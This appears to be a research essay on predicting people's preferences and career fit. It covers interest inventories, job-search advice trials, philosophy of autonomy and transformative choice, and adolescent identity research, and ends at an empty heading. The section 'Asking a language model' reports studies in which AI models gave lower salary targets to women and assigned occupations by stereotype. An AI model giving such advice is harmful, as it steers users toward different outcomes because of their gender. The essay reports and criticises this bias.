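Nye, Su and colleagues (2012), in *Vocational interests and performance*, combined 60 studies and found that interests are related to performance at work and in school. The match between a person's interests and the job predicted performance better than the interests alone. Their larger follow-up, *Interest congruence and performance* (2017), drew on 92 studies and 1,858 correlations. The correlation with performance was 0.32 for the match and 0.16 for interest scores alone.

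The link with satisfaction is weaker. Kevin Hoff and colleagues reviewed 105 studies with 39,602 participants, and *Impact of Interest Congruence on Study Outcomes* reports their result as a correlation of 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.21).

If fit and satisfaction both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.19 means that about 56 of every 100 people with better-than-average fit are more satisfied than average, compared with about 44 of every 100 people with worse-than-average fit. For performance, the same calculation gives about 60 and 40. By the formula at the end of the previous section, the spread in satisfaction among people with the same fit is still 98% of the spread among everyone. The newcomer can therefore learn very little from her match with teaching about how happy she would be as a teacher.

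Hoff told Fickman that satisfaction also depends on the organization, the supervisor, colleagues and pay, and that people can be very satisfied with work as long as they don't hate it. An interest test can't predict whether she would get on with the head teacher.

The studies may understate how much a very bad match matters. People who can't stand machines rarely become mechanics, so researchers have few such mechanics to study. Interest tests also do fairly well against the alternatives. *How well do career fit tests work?* (DeJong, 2024) describes a comparison of tests based on interests, values, personality, skills and knowledge. Interest fit best predicted job satisfaction, while knowledge and skill fit best predicted income.

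Employers also find it hard to predict performance. *How to find the right career for you*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, lists the correlations between various hiring tests and later job performance. The highest is 0.42, for structured interviews. The correlation is 0.24 for interest match, somewhat lower than in the 2017 analysis, and only 0.07 for years of experience.

### Too much, too little and the wrong type

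*Misfit matters* (2021) argues that earlier studies found weak links between fit and satisfaction partly because they measured fit badly, often reducing it to a single number. Suppose the newcomer would like to spend half her working day with people. A job with no contact and one with constant contact are equally far from what she wants, so both could get the same fit score, even though she might find the first unbearable and the second only tiring.

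In two large samples, the study found that getting more of a type of work than a person wanted often affected satisfaction differently from getting less, and that the pattern varied between Holland's types. People were also sometimes more satisfied when their interest in a type of work and the job's supply of it were both high than when both were low. Satisfaction seems to depend on whether a job supplies what a person wants, as well as on how similar the two profiles are. An assistant could therefore help someone more by telling them what a job has too much or too little of than by giving them an overall match of 82%.

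Her main type may also change with the test. *What Do Interest Inventories Measure?* (Chu, Russell and colleagues, 2022) compared four leading inventories. Scores for the same type were highly correlated across them, but people often got a different top type on different inventories. This can easily happen when two scores are close. The newcomer has 31 for Social and 26 for Artistic, and a test with more questions about dancing and fewer about nursing might reverse their order. Chu and colleagues found that the inventories cover partly different interests under the same six names.

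The full profile is probably more useful than the top type. *Does interest fit between student and study program lead to better outcomes?* (de Vries, Meeter and Huizinga, 2024) reviewed 23 studies of students in higher education. Students whose interests matched their course got slightly better grades, were slightly more likely to stay and were slightly more satisfied. These links were stronger when researchers used the whole profile to measure the match. Earlier reviews found average correlations of only about 0.1 between the match and students' satisfaction, but each average came from five or six results.

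### Why a hit may not have helped anyone

Suppose a 17-year-old has wanted to be a nurse since she was ten. On an interest test, she gives high ratings to caring for patients, gets a Social result and later becomes a nurse. Researchers count this as a correct prediction, but she learned nothing new from the test. It would have been useful only if it had led her to a career she hadn't considered or helped her avoid a mistake.

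As with film ratings, the fair test is whether interest tests predict better than people's own guesses. Hanna's analysis doesn't allow this comparison because it excluded studies that used people's stated career choice as the predictor. Some of the results it counted as correct predictions were matches with the occupation people said they planned to enter. The tests matched those plans 42.5% of the time, but simply asking people would have revealed them.

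Experience also changes interests. A teacher who has come to enjoy explaining fractions will get a higher Social score than she would have at 18. This may be one reason the hit rate is higher among people already in the job. It is also harder to interpret inventories that compare a beginner with established accountants, because some of those accountants may have grown to like the work.

A test can also predict careers accurately by repeating existing gender patterns. If most women who like science became nurses because engineering firms wouldn't hire them, a test that recommends nursing to such women will look accurate. Hanna found similar hit rates for men (51%) and women (49%), but that doesn't show that both got equally good advice.

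Test makers have argued for decades about whether to compare people's scores with those of their own sex or with everyone's. A woman who scores 20 on the Realistic scale, where women average 15 and men average 25, has a strong interest in practical work compared with other women but an average interest compared with everyone. Her suggested careers could therefore depend on which comparison the test uses. Hit rates were 54% when researchers compared people with their own sex and 60% when they used both sexes together, but the differences between scoring methods were not statistically significant.

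### Better scoring, and more of the same

Machine learning can find patterns in interest-test answers that a six-type profile misses. *Investigating machine learning's capacity to enhance the prediction of career choices* (Song, Shin and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 81,267 people. Machine learning predicted both employed people's occupations and unemployed people's aspirations more accurately overall than traditional profile matching, but it predicted rare kinds of job too seldom.

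An algorithm can raise its overall accuracy by ignoring rare jobs. If 1.7% of people work in artistic jobs, never predicting an artistic job makes it wrong about only those 1.7%. This is fine for forecasting the labour market, but bad for someone who would have made a good set designer.

Traditional tests can recommend careers with very few jobs because they don't account for how many jobs there are. 80,000 Hours describes a UK government test from 2020 that recommended many people become lock-keepers or professional boxers. The UK has about 1,000 professional boxers, and only a few dozen of them make a living from boxing alone.

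Systems that learn from career histories tend to suggest jobs close to the one a person already has. *STEP* (2026) compared several systems that predict someone's next occupation and measured how far their suggestions were from the current job. On this measure, values near 3 mean a move to a different major group of occupations. In one dataset, people's actual moves averaged 2.92, while the top suggestions from a common type of neural network averaged 1.83. Another system's top suggestions were almost identical to the current job. A sales assistant who asks such a system for new ideas may mostly get other sales jobs, although people in her position often move much further.

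### When a website suggests other occupations

Several research teams have run randomized trials of automated career advice for jobseekers. *Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost* (Belot, Kircher and Muller, 2019) followed 300 jobseekers in Edinburgh who searched real vacancies in a computer room once a week for 12 weeks. After three weeks, half of them could switch to a new search page. They entered the occupation they wanted, and the page suggested others that people from that occupation often move into or that need similar skills. One more click showed all the nearby vacancies in those occupations.

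The suggestions broadened people's searches about as much as three more months of unemployment normally would, and job interviews rose by 44%. Almost all of this came from people who had been searching narrowly. Those who already searched widely narrowed their searches, perhaps because they took the list as a sign that other occupations suited them less, and they did not get more interviews. The trial found no sign that more people got jobs, but it was too small to settle the question.

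The same team then ran a larger trial in Greater Manchester, described in *Do the Long-Term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice* (Belot, Kircher and Muller, 2022). Participants had been unemployed for more than five years on average, and over half had a disability. The paper covers 800 people who used the job search site. When they searched by occupation, those who received suggestions included nearly four times as many occupations as those who did not.

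Ten months after registering, about 16% of the comparison group had found a job lasting at least six months. The share was 3 to 5 percentage points higher among people who got suggestions. This difference was significant only at the 10% level, and not significant when the researchers included everyone who had registered, many of whom never searched on the site and so never saw a suggestion. Most of the benefit went to people unemployed for more than 18 months. The abstract of the version published in 2026 describes the effects as "positive, large", which is accurate about their size but omits their uncertainty.

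A much bigger trial by Belot, de Koning and colleagues gives firmer evidence. They emailed suggestions to two thirds of all registered jobseekers in certain occupations, and most recipients opened the email. Among unemployed people whose own occupations had poor prospects, employment, hours and income each rose by about 4%. A French website that offered personalized advice on where to look, along with planning help and reminders, had little or no effect. Belot and colleagues suggest that their advice worked better because it led straight to vacancies.

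Automated suggestions can broaden a job search and sometimes help people find work, mostly people who have been looking in too few places or in places with few jobs. The Manchester trial couldn't show whether the extra jobs would otherwise have gone to other applicants. These trials measured interviews, employment and earnings, not whether people liked the work, and staying in a job for six months is at best a weak sign that they did.

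Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, tried to account for people's wishes as well. They worked with the French public employment service, which already had one system that ranked vacancies by jobseekers' stated preferences and another that ranked them by the chance of being hired. In their model, a vacancy's value depends on both. Suppose the newcomer would gain 10 points from a theatre job but has a 5% chance of getting it, and would gain 4 points from a sales job with a 30% chance. Ignoring the effort of applying, the theatre vacancy is worth 0.5 points to her on average and the sales vacancy 1.2.

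In two randomized experiments by Bied and colleagues, people clicked and applied more often when a system combined the two kinds of information. They designed the experiments to compare systems, not to measure whether more people found jobs. They also assume that a jobseeker can tell from reading a vacancy how much she would like the job, but the newcomer can't tell how much she would like sales until she has tried it.

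### Asking a language model

A person can ask a language model for career advice by describing herself instead of answering a fixed set of questions, but the model may make assumptions about what she leaves out. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent 86,000 requests for advice on negotiating a job offer. The candidates had identical qualifications, and the prompts gave no information about their families or what they wanted from the job.

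In the main experiment, only the candidate's name and pronouns revealed their gender. All four models recommended higher salary targets for men. The gap was smallest with Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest with Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. The models also prioritized remote work and parental leave more for women, and company shares and relocation help more for men. In an earlier experiment with open-ended questions, 80% of mentions of childcare support came in advice to women, and 89% of mentions of working with clients came in advice to men.

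This advice is about the terms of a job, but it could also affect what a person learns about herself. If the newcomer's assistant tells her to ask for flexible hours and tells a man to ask for client work, he is more likely to find out whether he enjoys dealing with clients. Some women do want flexible hours most, but the assistant has no good reason to guess this from her name when it could ask her. Born and colleagues tested only the advice, so its effect on people's careers is unknown.

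Other studies suggest that the bias depends on the task and the instructions. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), researchers had a model write essays about people's careers. With a deliberately biased prompt, 93.5% of the essays about women recommended stereotypically female occupations. With a neutral prompt, the model recommended stereotypically male occupations in 67.5% of essays for both women and men, which still leaves out many jobs that either might like.

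A model's first suggestions can also be very narrow. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers had Llama 3.1 70B assign occupations to people. It made every Hispanic person a teacher or a nurse, and gave 98% of the men one of five occupations. This wasn't career advice, and the model is now old, but someone who asks for a single suggestion may get a similarly predictable answer. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the related concern that models which favour AI-related options could narrow what people study and which careers they look into.

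### Choosing what to try first

An interest test can still save a young worker time if she uses it to choose which field to try first. Suppose only one of six fields suits her, and she needs a year in each to find out. If she tries them in random order, she needs 3.5 years on average to find the right one. If she starts with the pick of a test that is right 40% of the time, roughly the hit rate in studies that tested people first, and then tries the others in random order if it is wrong, the average falls to 2.8 years. The test saves her about eight months on average.

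If everyone tried only the field the test picked, 60 in 100 would never find the one that suits them. A student who settles on teaching at 18 because of one high score, without exploring anything else, takes this risk. The 40% figure may also overstate how well the test predicts fit, because it counts the fields people entered, which may not be the ones that suited them best.

Few people can spend a year in each of six fields, but they can start with shorter trials. 80,000 Hours recommends reading about a job and talking to people who do it, then doing a project of one to four weeks, before committing to an internship or a degree. The newcomer could spend a day in a primary school before she answers either job offer. She might also ask her assistant to name one occupation that her scores suggest would not suit her, in case the test is wrong.

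## What people may lose when someone else finds their preferences for them

So far, the main reason for people to try things themselves has been that predictions are often wrong. Suppose the newcomer's assistant is never wrong. It tells her that she would love salsa, tire of pottery within a month and be happier teaching than selling. She takes its word for it all and avoids a lot of dull evenings and perhaps a few years in the wrong job.

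Philosophers have offered several reasons to think she has still lost something. Most are instrumental, meaning that searching is good because of what it leads to, such as better judgement in later choices. She could in principle get those benefits another way. An intrinsic reason would be that finding out for herself is worth something even if it leads to nothing else, and no assistant could make up for that loss.

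### Choosing as exercise

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), compared the mind to a muscle. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. People exercise perception, judgement and even moral preference only when they make a choice.
2. These abilities, like muscles, improve only with use.
3. Someone who lets others pick her plan of life makes no choice.
4. So her abilities stay undeveloped, even if the plan is a good one.

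Mill gave three reasons not to follow custom blindly. Other people's experience may be too narrow, or they may have misread it. Their conclusions may be right in general but wrong for a particular person. And even if a custom is good and suits someone, following it merely because it is the custom develops none of that person's abilities. Only the third reason would still apply to a perfect assistant. Mill considered a case close to this one. He accepted that a person might reach "some good path" without using these abilities, and asked what his "comparative worth as a human being" would then be.

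Mill's comparison of these abilities to muscles is a claim about psychology that seems plausible, though he offered little evidence for it. Someone who lets an assistant pick her evening class can still exercise them by choosing her friends and deciding how to vote. Mill thought people use these abilities in proportion to how much of their conduct they decide for themselves, so on his view she loses little by handing over one choice but a lot by handing over most of them.

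It is also unclear why she would need the skill if the assistant is always right. She would need it if the assistant might disappear or change owners, or if the same judgement helps her where no assistant can, such as in deciding whether to forgive a friend. Mill's deeper answer is that people matter for more than their results. He thought it would be a loss to replace people with machines, even if the machines could build houses, fight battles and say prayers. Most readers will agree, but this doesn't show that a person who takes good advice has become like a machine.

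Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* applies a similar argument to AI. If a system offers the newcomer three classes, she still decides, but she picks from a list instead of working out what she wants. The essay argues that this gives her less practice in deliberating. If the system books the class, she gets no practice at all. As a good counterexample, the essay points to pilots who use autopilot. They still know how to fly, and human judgement has moved to setting the rules and supervising. Unlike pilots, though, who have to keep training, the newcomer doesn't have to practise choosing.

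### Experiments that other people learn from

Mill also thought that society needs "different experiments of living":

1. Nobody knows in advance which ways of living are good, or for whom.
2. People can find out only if somebody tries them.
3. Everyone else can learn from the results.
4. So when people stop experimenting, others lose too.

AI assistants still depend on people experimenting for themselves, because they base their predictions largely on the reports and behaviour of people who have tried things. If a new kind of percussion class opens and everyone waits for a reliable prediction before trying it, nobody will have the data to make one. Somebody also has to invent the class before an assistant can match anyone with it.

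This is a good reason for some people to keep experimenting, but the newcomer need not be one of them. Mill himself thought that few people's experiments would improve on established practice. If the newcomer doesn't experiment, the loss falls on other people.

Mill complained that his contemporaries asked what was suitable to their position instead of what they preferred. Raicu, in *On Recommendation Algorithms and What Makes Us Boring* (2021), discusses a newer form of conformity. Some people scroll quickly past posts outside their main interests, or hesitate before watching an unusual film, in case the algorithm treats their curiosity as a settled taste. They try fewer things so that their recommendations stay accurate. A perfect assistant would distinguish curiosity from settled taste, but people who use an imperfect one may end up with narrower tastes than they would otherwise have had.

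### Experiences nobody can describe in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have known beforehand and changes what she values. Having a first child is the standard example. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, starts from a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, knows every scientific fact about colour, but she doesn't know what it is like to see red until she leaves. Paul argues that people who have never had a child similarly can't know what parenthood would be like for them until they have one.

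Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, set out Paul's argument in steps, roughly as follows:

1. Some choices may lead to an experience unlike any the person has had.
2. She can't know beforehand what that experience will be like.
3. If she doesn't know what it will be like, she can't rationally judge how good it would be for her.
4. If she can't judge that, she can't rationally choose.
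5. So she can't make these choices rationally.

Dougherty and colleagues argue that people can judge how good an experience would be without knowing what it is like. They imagine a funfair with a Mystery Closet that is free to enter. Thousands of customers have gone in, and every one of them greatly valued the experience. Someone who has no idea what happens inside can still see that it makes sense to go in. People also don't have to undergo torture to know that they should avoid it. If half of those who eat durian, a pungent fruit, like it and half find it slightly nauseating, a newcomer can treat trying it as a gamble at even odds. They also point out that Paul's argument would rule out almost every decision, since even a first date might lead to parenthood.

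A person can rationally act on the predictions of an assistant with a flawless record. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, accepts that expert advice can make up for not knowing what one will like. But telling a man who has been blind from birth that green will be his favourite colour after an operation doesn't teach him what green is like. Paul thinks this matters because such choices have drawbacks. The man would probably get around less well than before, and his relationships would change. Knowing what sight is like could help him understand why he was willing to accept those drawbacks.

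Paul's other argument is harder to answer:

1. The experience will change what the person cares about.
2. A prediction that she will be happy afterwards describes how the changed person will feel.
3. The contentment of that changed person isn't enough to give her, as she is now, a reason to become her.
4. So even a perfect prediction of happiness can't settle the choice.

Paul argues that even if everyone who had a frontal lobotomy seemed content afterwards, that would be a poor reason to have one. The example is somewhat loaded, because a lobotomy also damages a person's abilities. People's values also change when they move abroad or make new friends, and their contentment afterwards surely matters. Still, the example shows that an assistant that predicts only happiness leaves out part of the decision.

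*Transformative experiences and reliance on moral testimony* (Harman, 2015) defends relying on what parents report about their lives, but discusses the objection that parents are glad their children exist and may reasonably be glad even if their own lives are worse as a result. An assistant could therefore correctly predict that someone will be glad she had a child without showing that her life will go better.

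Paul concludes that a person facing such a choice should ask whether she wants to discover who she would become, and that nobody else should decide this for her. Dougherty and colleagues reply that a person can choose from her own point of view either by imagining the experience from the inside or by aiming to satisfy her own desires. They think only the second is relevant to authenticity, and other people's reports can help her do it. This seems right for evening classes, which rarely change anyone's deepest values. For parenthood, their reply doesn't settle whether she should go by the desires she has now or the ones she will have later.

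Paul's argument also gives little support to trial and error, because nobody can try being a parent for a month and then stop. Paul objects to letting other people decide. An assistant could tell a prospective parent everything it knows about how she would change, and then leave the decision to her.

### Adding up past, present and future selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, tries to work out which desires should count. In one example, Aneri can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer. Given her current values, conservation suits her and police work would frustrate her. But if she joined the police, she would probably come to value conformity more, and the job would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now.

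Pettigrew proposes that a person should treat herself as a group of past, present and future selves with different values, and average what they think of each option:

V = aP + bN + cF

Here P, N and F are the values that Aneri's past, present and future selves place on the option, and the weights a, b and c add up to 1. Suppose she ignores her past values (a = 0). Her present self would give conservation 8 points and police work 4. Working in conservation wouldn't change her values, so her future self there would also give it 8. Her future self in the police would give police work 9. Conservation then scores 8 whatever the weights are, and police work scores 4b + 9(1 − b), or 9 − 5b. She should join the police only if she gives her present values less than a fifth of the weight.

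Another of Pettigrew's examples concerns past values. Blandine wanted to be a musician for years but has recently committed herself to physics. She receives an offer to study physics on the same day that friends invite her to join a band. If her past values count, music gets some weight in her decision even though she no longer wants to be a musician.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves too much like other people. Paul also doubts that the values of these different selves can be compared. Aneri's rating of 8 today and her rating of 9 in ten years might not be on the same scale.

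A perfect assistant could forecast how satisfied Aneri would be in each job, but it couldn't determine from data about her future how much her present values should count. If it chooses that weighting without telling her, it makes the most important part of the decision for her.

### Preferences that don't exist yet

An assistant may also have nothing to find. Agnes Callard, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, calls the effort to acquire a value one doesn't yet have aspiration. Someone who wants to become a wine connoisseur can't yet taste what connoisseurs appreciate. She has what Callard calls a proleptic reason to keep tasting, which is a provisional reason that rests on a vague idea of a good she hopes to understand later. On this view, a case against shortcuts might go as follows:

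1. An assistant can find a person's preference only if she already has it.
2. People form some preferences by working to acquire them.
3. What they end up valuing depends partly on how they go about it.
4. So before they start, there is no such preference for an assistant to find.

The conclusion follows, but a perfect assistant could still correctly tell the newcomer that she will love wine after two years of tasting. She would have to do the tasting herself, because nobody else can acquire the taste for her. If she starts only because the assistant promised her enjoyment, she isn't yet aspiring in Callard's sense, though she might begin to once she notices differences between wines. Presumably many people take something up because a friend told them to, and come to love it.

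Because predictions can be self-fulfilling, an assistant can't always choose between them on accuracy alone. If the newcomer would keep at salsa and come to love it after a favourable prediction, but stay home after an unfavourable one, either prediction would be accurate. The assistant needs some other basis for choosing, and its choice will help determine what she likes.

Questions can shape people's preferences too, but they leave more of the thinking to the person. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) describes a lawyer who becomes frustrated with her career only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself working as a lawyer. Thinking about the question leads her to want to be a painter. Brown accepts that the conversation partly constructed this desire, but argues that the lawyer still needs to understand herself to construct a desire that will make her happy.

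The encyclopedia also covers Ruth Chang, who thinks some choices create reasons. In her view, when a person's other reasons don't settle a choice, she can commit herself to one option and so become someone for whom it is right. If the newcomer would be equally happy as a teacher or a nurse, the assistant has no better option to find. It could pick one at random, but it couldn't make the commitment for her.

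### Knowing something and being told it

People can know about a taste because someone has told them or because they have felt it. Philosophers call the second kind knowledge by acquaintance. This suggests a further argument:

1. When an assistant tells the newcomer that she loves salsa, she learns a true fact about herself.
2. When she dances and loves it, she also learns what loving it is like.
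3. That second kind of knowledge is worth having.
4. So she loses something if she only gets told.

The loss is smaller than it first appears, though each step of the argument seems true. Once the assistant has told her, she goes to the class and knows what salsa is like by the end of the evening. She misses only what the assistant correctly advised her to skip, so she never gets bored at pottery or finds out that she hates being watched while she draws. Those evenings could have helped her work out what she likes about salsa, and so what to look for if the class closes.

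An assistant could make up for some of this by explaining its predictions. Brown imagines advising a partner to take a new job. "You should" is less useful than "you should, because you would make a great manager", which the partner can compare with her own view of herself. If the reason is a commute half as long, she may decide that it doesn't matter to her.

People who aren't told why a system shows them something may guess the wrong reason. Brown describes Farah, who considers herself a progressive Muslim but keeps seeing content aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she behaves like a conservative and starts to avoid her conservative relatives. But the system may have chosen the content because of where she lives, in which case she has avoided them for no good reason.

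Recommendations can also help people understand themselves. The journalist Ellie House realized that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. Brown discusses an objection by Casey Doyle, who argues that people who accept an algorithm's conclusions about their own minds are no longer making up their minds for themselves. Doyle's example is a wristband that infers emotions from a person's tone of voice. It would be odd for someone to say that she must be angry because her wristband indicated it. Brown replies that House didn't defer in this way, because she treated the recommendations as a reason to ask herself a question and then answered it herself.

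Doyle's objection seems stronger for states of mind that involve a commitment. "I would enjoy salsa" is a forecast, and the newcomer has no special authority over whether it will turn out to be right. "I want to be a teacher" also expresses a commitment, so if a friend asks whether she wants to teach and she replies that her assistant predicts she does, she hasn't answered the question.

### The case for handing the search over

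*Autonomy and Orthonomy* lists Mikhail Valdman among the critics of autonomy and related values. In *Outsourcing Self-Government* (2010), Valdman argues that handing decisions to an expert who serves one's own values need not be bad. The argument might be set out like this:

1. It matters that the newcomer's life reflects her own values.
2. An expert who knows those values and serves them faithfully can arrange this at least as well as she can.
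3. Making the decisions herself adds nothing of value beyond their results.
4. So she loses nothing by letting the expert decide.

Ordinary life gives this some support. People read books their friends recommend, eat at restaurants with good ratings and choose careers partly because a relative thought they would do well. Brown calls people "recommended selves" for this reason. Few would pity a woman because her sister found her the perfect flat. If that help is harmless, it is hard to see why help from a more accurate source would be worse.

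Friends and parents, though, often give someone something to think about rather than a verdict. Brown imagines a mother who asks her son, who wants to be a cancer doctor, how he would feel about breaking bad news to patients several times a month. He can consider her question and argue with her.

Searching also takes time. If the newcomer would have spent six Thursdays trying classes, an assistant that finds salsa at once frees six evenings for her to dance or look for something the assistant knows nothing about. Gârbacea also counts reduced mental effort among the benefits of personalization. This partly answers Mill, because she can exercise her judgement on choices she cares about more. The answer is weaker if she hands those choices over too, because she could end up with none left to practise on, even though each shortcut may be harmless by itself.

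The argument also depends on the expert serving her values, not just predicting her behaviour. She might want to watch a video but wish she didn't want to. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt would call this a conflict between a first-order and a second-order desire. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which 78% of participants set binding limits on their own phone use and still had them in place in the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day. An assistant that perfectly predicted their earlier habits would have given them more of what many were trying to cut down on.

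Valdman's argument is strongest when a person has settled values and needs to find something that fits them. If she is still forming her values, as many adolescents are, the expert has no settled values to work from, and Paul's and Callard's arguments are stronger.

### Two people with the same tastes

To find out whether searching has intrinsic value, we can compare two people who differ only in whether they searched. Say Maya and Ines are both 35. Both love salsa, teach in primary schools and are equally happy. Maya tried four evening classes and two other jobs first, while Ines followed an assistant's predictions from the start. For a fair comparison, everything else that searching might bring has to be the same too:

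| Possible benefit of searching | What must be equal |
|---|---|
| Practice in choosing | Both now have equally good judgement |
| Lessons for others | Nobody learned anything from Maya's trials |
| Self-knowledge | Both understand equally well why they like what they like |
| Enjoyment | Both have been equally happy over their whole lives, including Maya's bad evenings |

If Maya's life still seems better, the search itself must be worth something. If it doesn't, searching matters only for its results.

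Many people will probably feel that Maya's life is more her own. This feeling is weak evidence, because people who search in real life usually do learn more, which is hard to set aside. *Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* tries to control for this by assuming that making one's own decisions adds nothing to one's well-being, and considers a patient deciding about a complicated operation. If the patient still wanted to decide for himself, he would seem to value choosing for its own sake. But he might just find it hard to believe that anyone else would choose as carefully.

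People seem to care about how they reach a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study by Oktar and Lombrozo in which participants imagined choosing between two romantic partners. One was the better match according to a method they were told to regard as accurate, and the other felt right. Participants strongly favoured the one who felt right. This shows what people want, and a later section covers what they will give up to keep control, but neither shows that they are right to want it.

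The comparison also depends on how large the difference in happiness is. If Maya's search had involved only two dull evenings, someone who valued searching for its own sake could reasonably think it was worthwhile. If it had involved ten miserable years in sales, searching would have to be very valuable in itself to make up for them.

A third person, Rosa, tried the same classes and jobs as Maya, but only because friends and relatives pushed her into each one. If Rosa's life seems no more her own than Ines's, then Ines lost out by not deciding for herself, and going through the bad evenings would have added nothing. An assistant could have let Ines decide by explaining its predictions and asking her what she wanted to do.

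## Advising young people who are still forming an identity

A teenager who asks an assistant which career would suit her may not yet have stable values on which it could base an answer. The psychologist Erik Erikson thought that forming an identity was the main task of adolescence. By identity he meant, roughly, a person's confidence that she is still the same person she was and that other people see her that way too. He also thought that young people need what he called a psychosocial moratorium, a period for trying out roles before anyone expects them to commit. Joining a church and a debating society one year and leaving both by the next would be a normal use of this period.

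In 1966, James Marcia reduced this to two questions. Has the young person explored alternatives, and has she committed to one? The answers give four identity statuses. Suppose Nell is 17 and her mother owns a pharmacy. Her career plans might look like this in each status:

| Status | Explored? | Committed? | Nell's plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | No | No | She hasn't thought about careers and changes the subject when anyone asks. |
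| Moratorium | Yes | No | She has spent a week at a vet's and a week at a newspaper, and can't decide. |
| Foreclosure | No | Yes | She will study pharmacy because her family has always assumed she would. |
| Achievement | Yes | Yes | She tried the vet's and the newspaper, and then chose pharmacy. |

Nell becomes a pharmacist in both foreclosure and achievement, so her choice alone doesn't show which status she is in. Psychologists usually regard achievement as the most mature status. On this view, an assistant could correctly predict that pharmacy will suit her and still harm her, if she commits to it without looking at anything else. Whether she would be harmed depends on how much better off people are when they explore first.

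### Exploring and going round in circles

Some exploring never gets a person closer to a decision. Verschueren, Rassart and colleagues (2017), in *Identity Statuses throughout Adolescence and Emerging Adulthood*, use a later model that separates three kinds:

- Exploration in breadth means comparing different options. Nell reads about veterinary science, journalism and pharmacy, and spends a week at each kind of workplace.
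- Exploration in depth means examining a choice she has already made. She has picked pharmacy, and asks several pharmacists what they dislike about the work.
- Ruminative exploration means worrying about the same question without making progress. She lies awake comparing the same three courses every night for a year.

Young people often begin with breadth, make a commitment and then use exploration in depth to check whether it feels like their own.

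Verschueren and colleagues combined 19 surveys covering a total of 7,906 people aged 14 to 30 in Flanders, Belgium. They classed 16% as being in achievement, 15% in foreclosure, 16% in moratorium and 27% in diffusion. About half of those in diffusion were troubled by it. The other 26% had moderate scores on every measure. About 26% of people with jobs were in foreclosure, compared with 13% of college and university students, perhaps because a job leaves less opportunity to explore alternatives.

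But the questionnaire mostly asks about the present, such as whether people regularly think over several plans for the future. Someone who explored a lot at 19 and had settled down by 25 could end up in the foreclosure group, although she belongs in the achievement group by Marcia's definition. The foreclosure group was also the oldest on average, which is consistent with some of its members having already finished exploring.

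### Commitment and well-being

Verschueren and colleagues describe earlier studies, mostly of students, in which self-esteem and well-being were high both in people who had explored before committing to an identity (achievement) and in people who had committed without much exploring (foreclosure). If exploring first matters, the achievement group should be doing better. People in moratorium, who were exploring but hadn't yet committed, had more symptoms of depression and anxiety, even though they were doing what Erikson thought adolescents should do. People in troubled diffusion, who ruminate a lot but don't commit, did worst.

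Weller, de Moor and Klimstra (2025), in *Age Patterns in Dual‐Cycle Identity Processes and Their Associations With Life Satisfaction*, found a similar pattern among 3,869 adults in England aged 18 to 97:

| What people reported | Correlation with life satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Commitment | 0.41 |
| Exploration in depth | 0.16 |
| Exploration in breadth | 0.05 |
| Ruminative exploration | −0.26 |

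The figure for breadth may be tiny because two opposite effects offset each other. People who compared more options were more likely to have made commitments (a correlation of 0.44), which went with satisfaction, but also more likely to ruminate (0.48), which went with dissatisfaction.

The link between commitment and well-being may partly come from the wording of the survey questions. One common questionnaire measures commitment to education partly by asking students whether it "gives me certainty in life". A cheerful student might well agree even if she had never considered another course.

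Feeling well may also make it easier to commit. De Lise, Luyckx and Crocetti (2023), in *Identity Matters for Well-Being*, surveyed 1,396 Italian high school students four times in a year. Students who were more committed to their education or their best friend tended to report higher well-being later, and those with higher well-being tended to report more commitment later. Some people in moratorium may therefore be putting off a choice because they already feel low, so their low mood need not come from exploring.

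### Does exploring pay off later?

Exploring an identity could be unpleasant at 17 and still lead to a better life at 30, so researchers would have to follow the same people for years to find out. Becht, Nelemans and colleagues (2021), in *Daily Identity Dynamics in Adolescence Shaping Identity in Emerging Adulthood*, followed 494 Dutch teenagers from age 13 to 24. For the first five years, the teenagers answered questions online every weekday for three separate weeks a year, or 75 days in total. They reported how confident their school made them feel that day, how often they had thought about it and whether it would be better to look for another one. They answered the same questions about their best friend.

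Becht and colleagues then looked at how the participants' identities developed between 18 and 24. In education, 39% were in achievement, 46% in a status similar to foreclosure and 15% in moratorium. Teenagers who often doubted their choice of school were more likely to be in moratorium as young adults, especially if their doubts tended to last from one day to the next. So early doubt didn't reliably turn into firm commitment.

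This is weak evidence against exploring, because wishing for a different school is not the same as trying one. The study measured people's later identity, not their happiness, so it can't show whether the explorers ended up better off. There is a hint in favour of exploring in depth, since teenagers who thought more about their best friend were more likely to reach achievement in their friendships than to settle into the status similar to foreclosure. The equivalent result for education could be due to chance.

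Weller and colleagues questioned each person only once, so they can't show a later benefit either. In their data, exploration in depth was more strongly linked to life satisfaction among younger adults, and rumination was more strongly linked to dissatisfaction among older ones. They also cite a study in which adolescents who explored more before moving to secondary school adjusted better there, and another in which exploring in breadth was linked to depressive symptoms among people in their late twenties but not among younger people. The timing may therefore matter, with exploration helping most shortly before a big decision and feeling worst once everyone else seems to have decided.

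None of this shows that teenagers who explore widely become happier adults. The earlier section's comparison of Scottish and English graduates is better evidence that sampling helps people choose, since the Scots were less likely to leave their field for unrelated work. But the Scots weren't clearly more satisfied or better paid.

### When exploring costs too much

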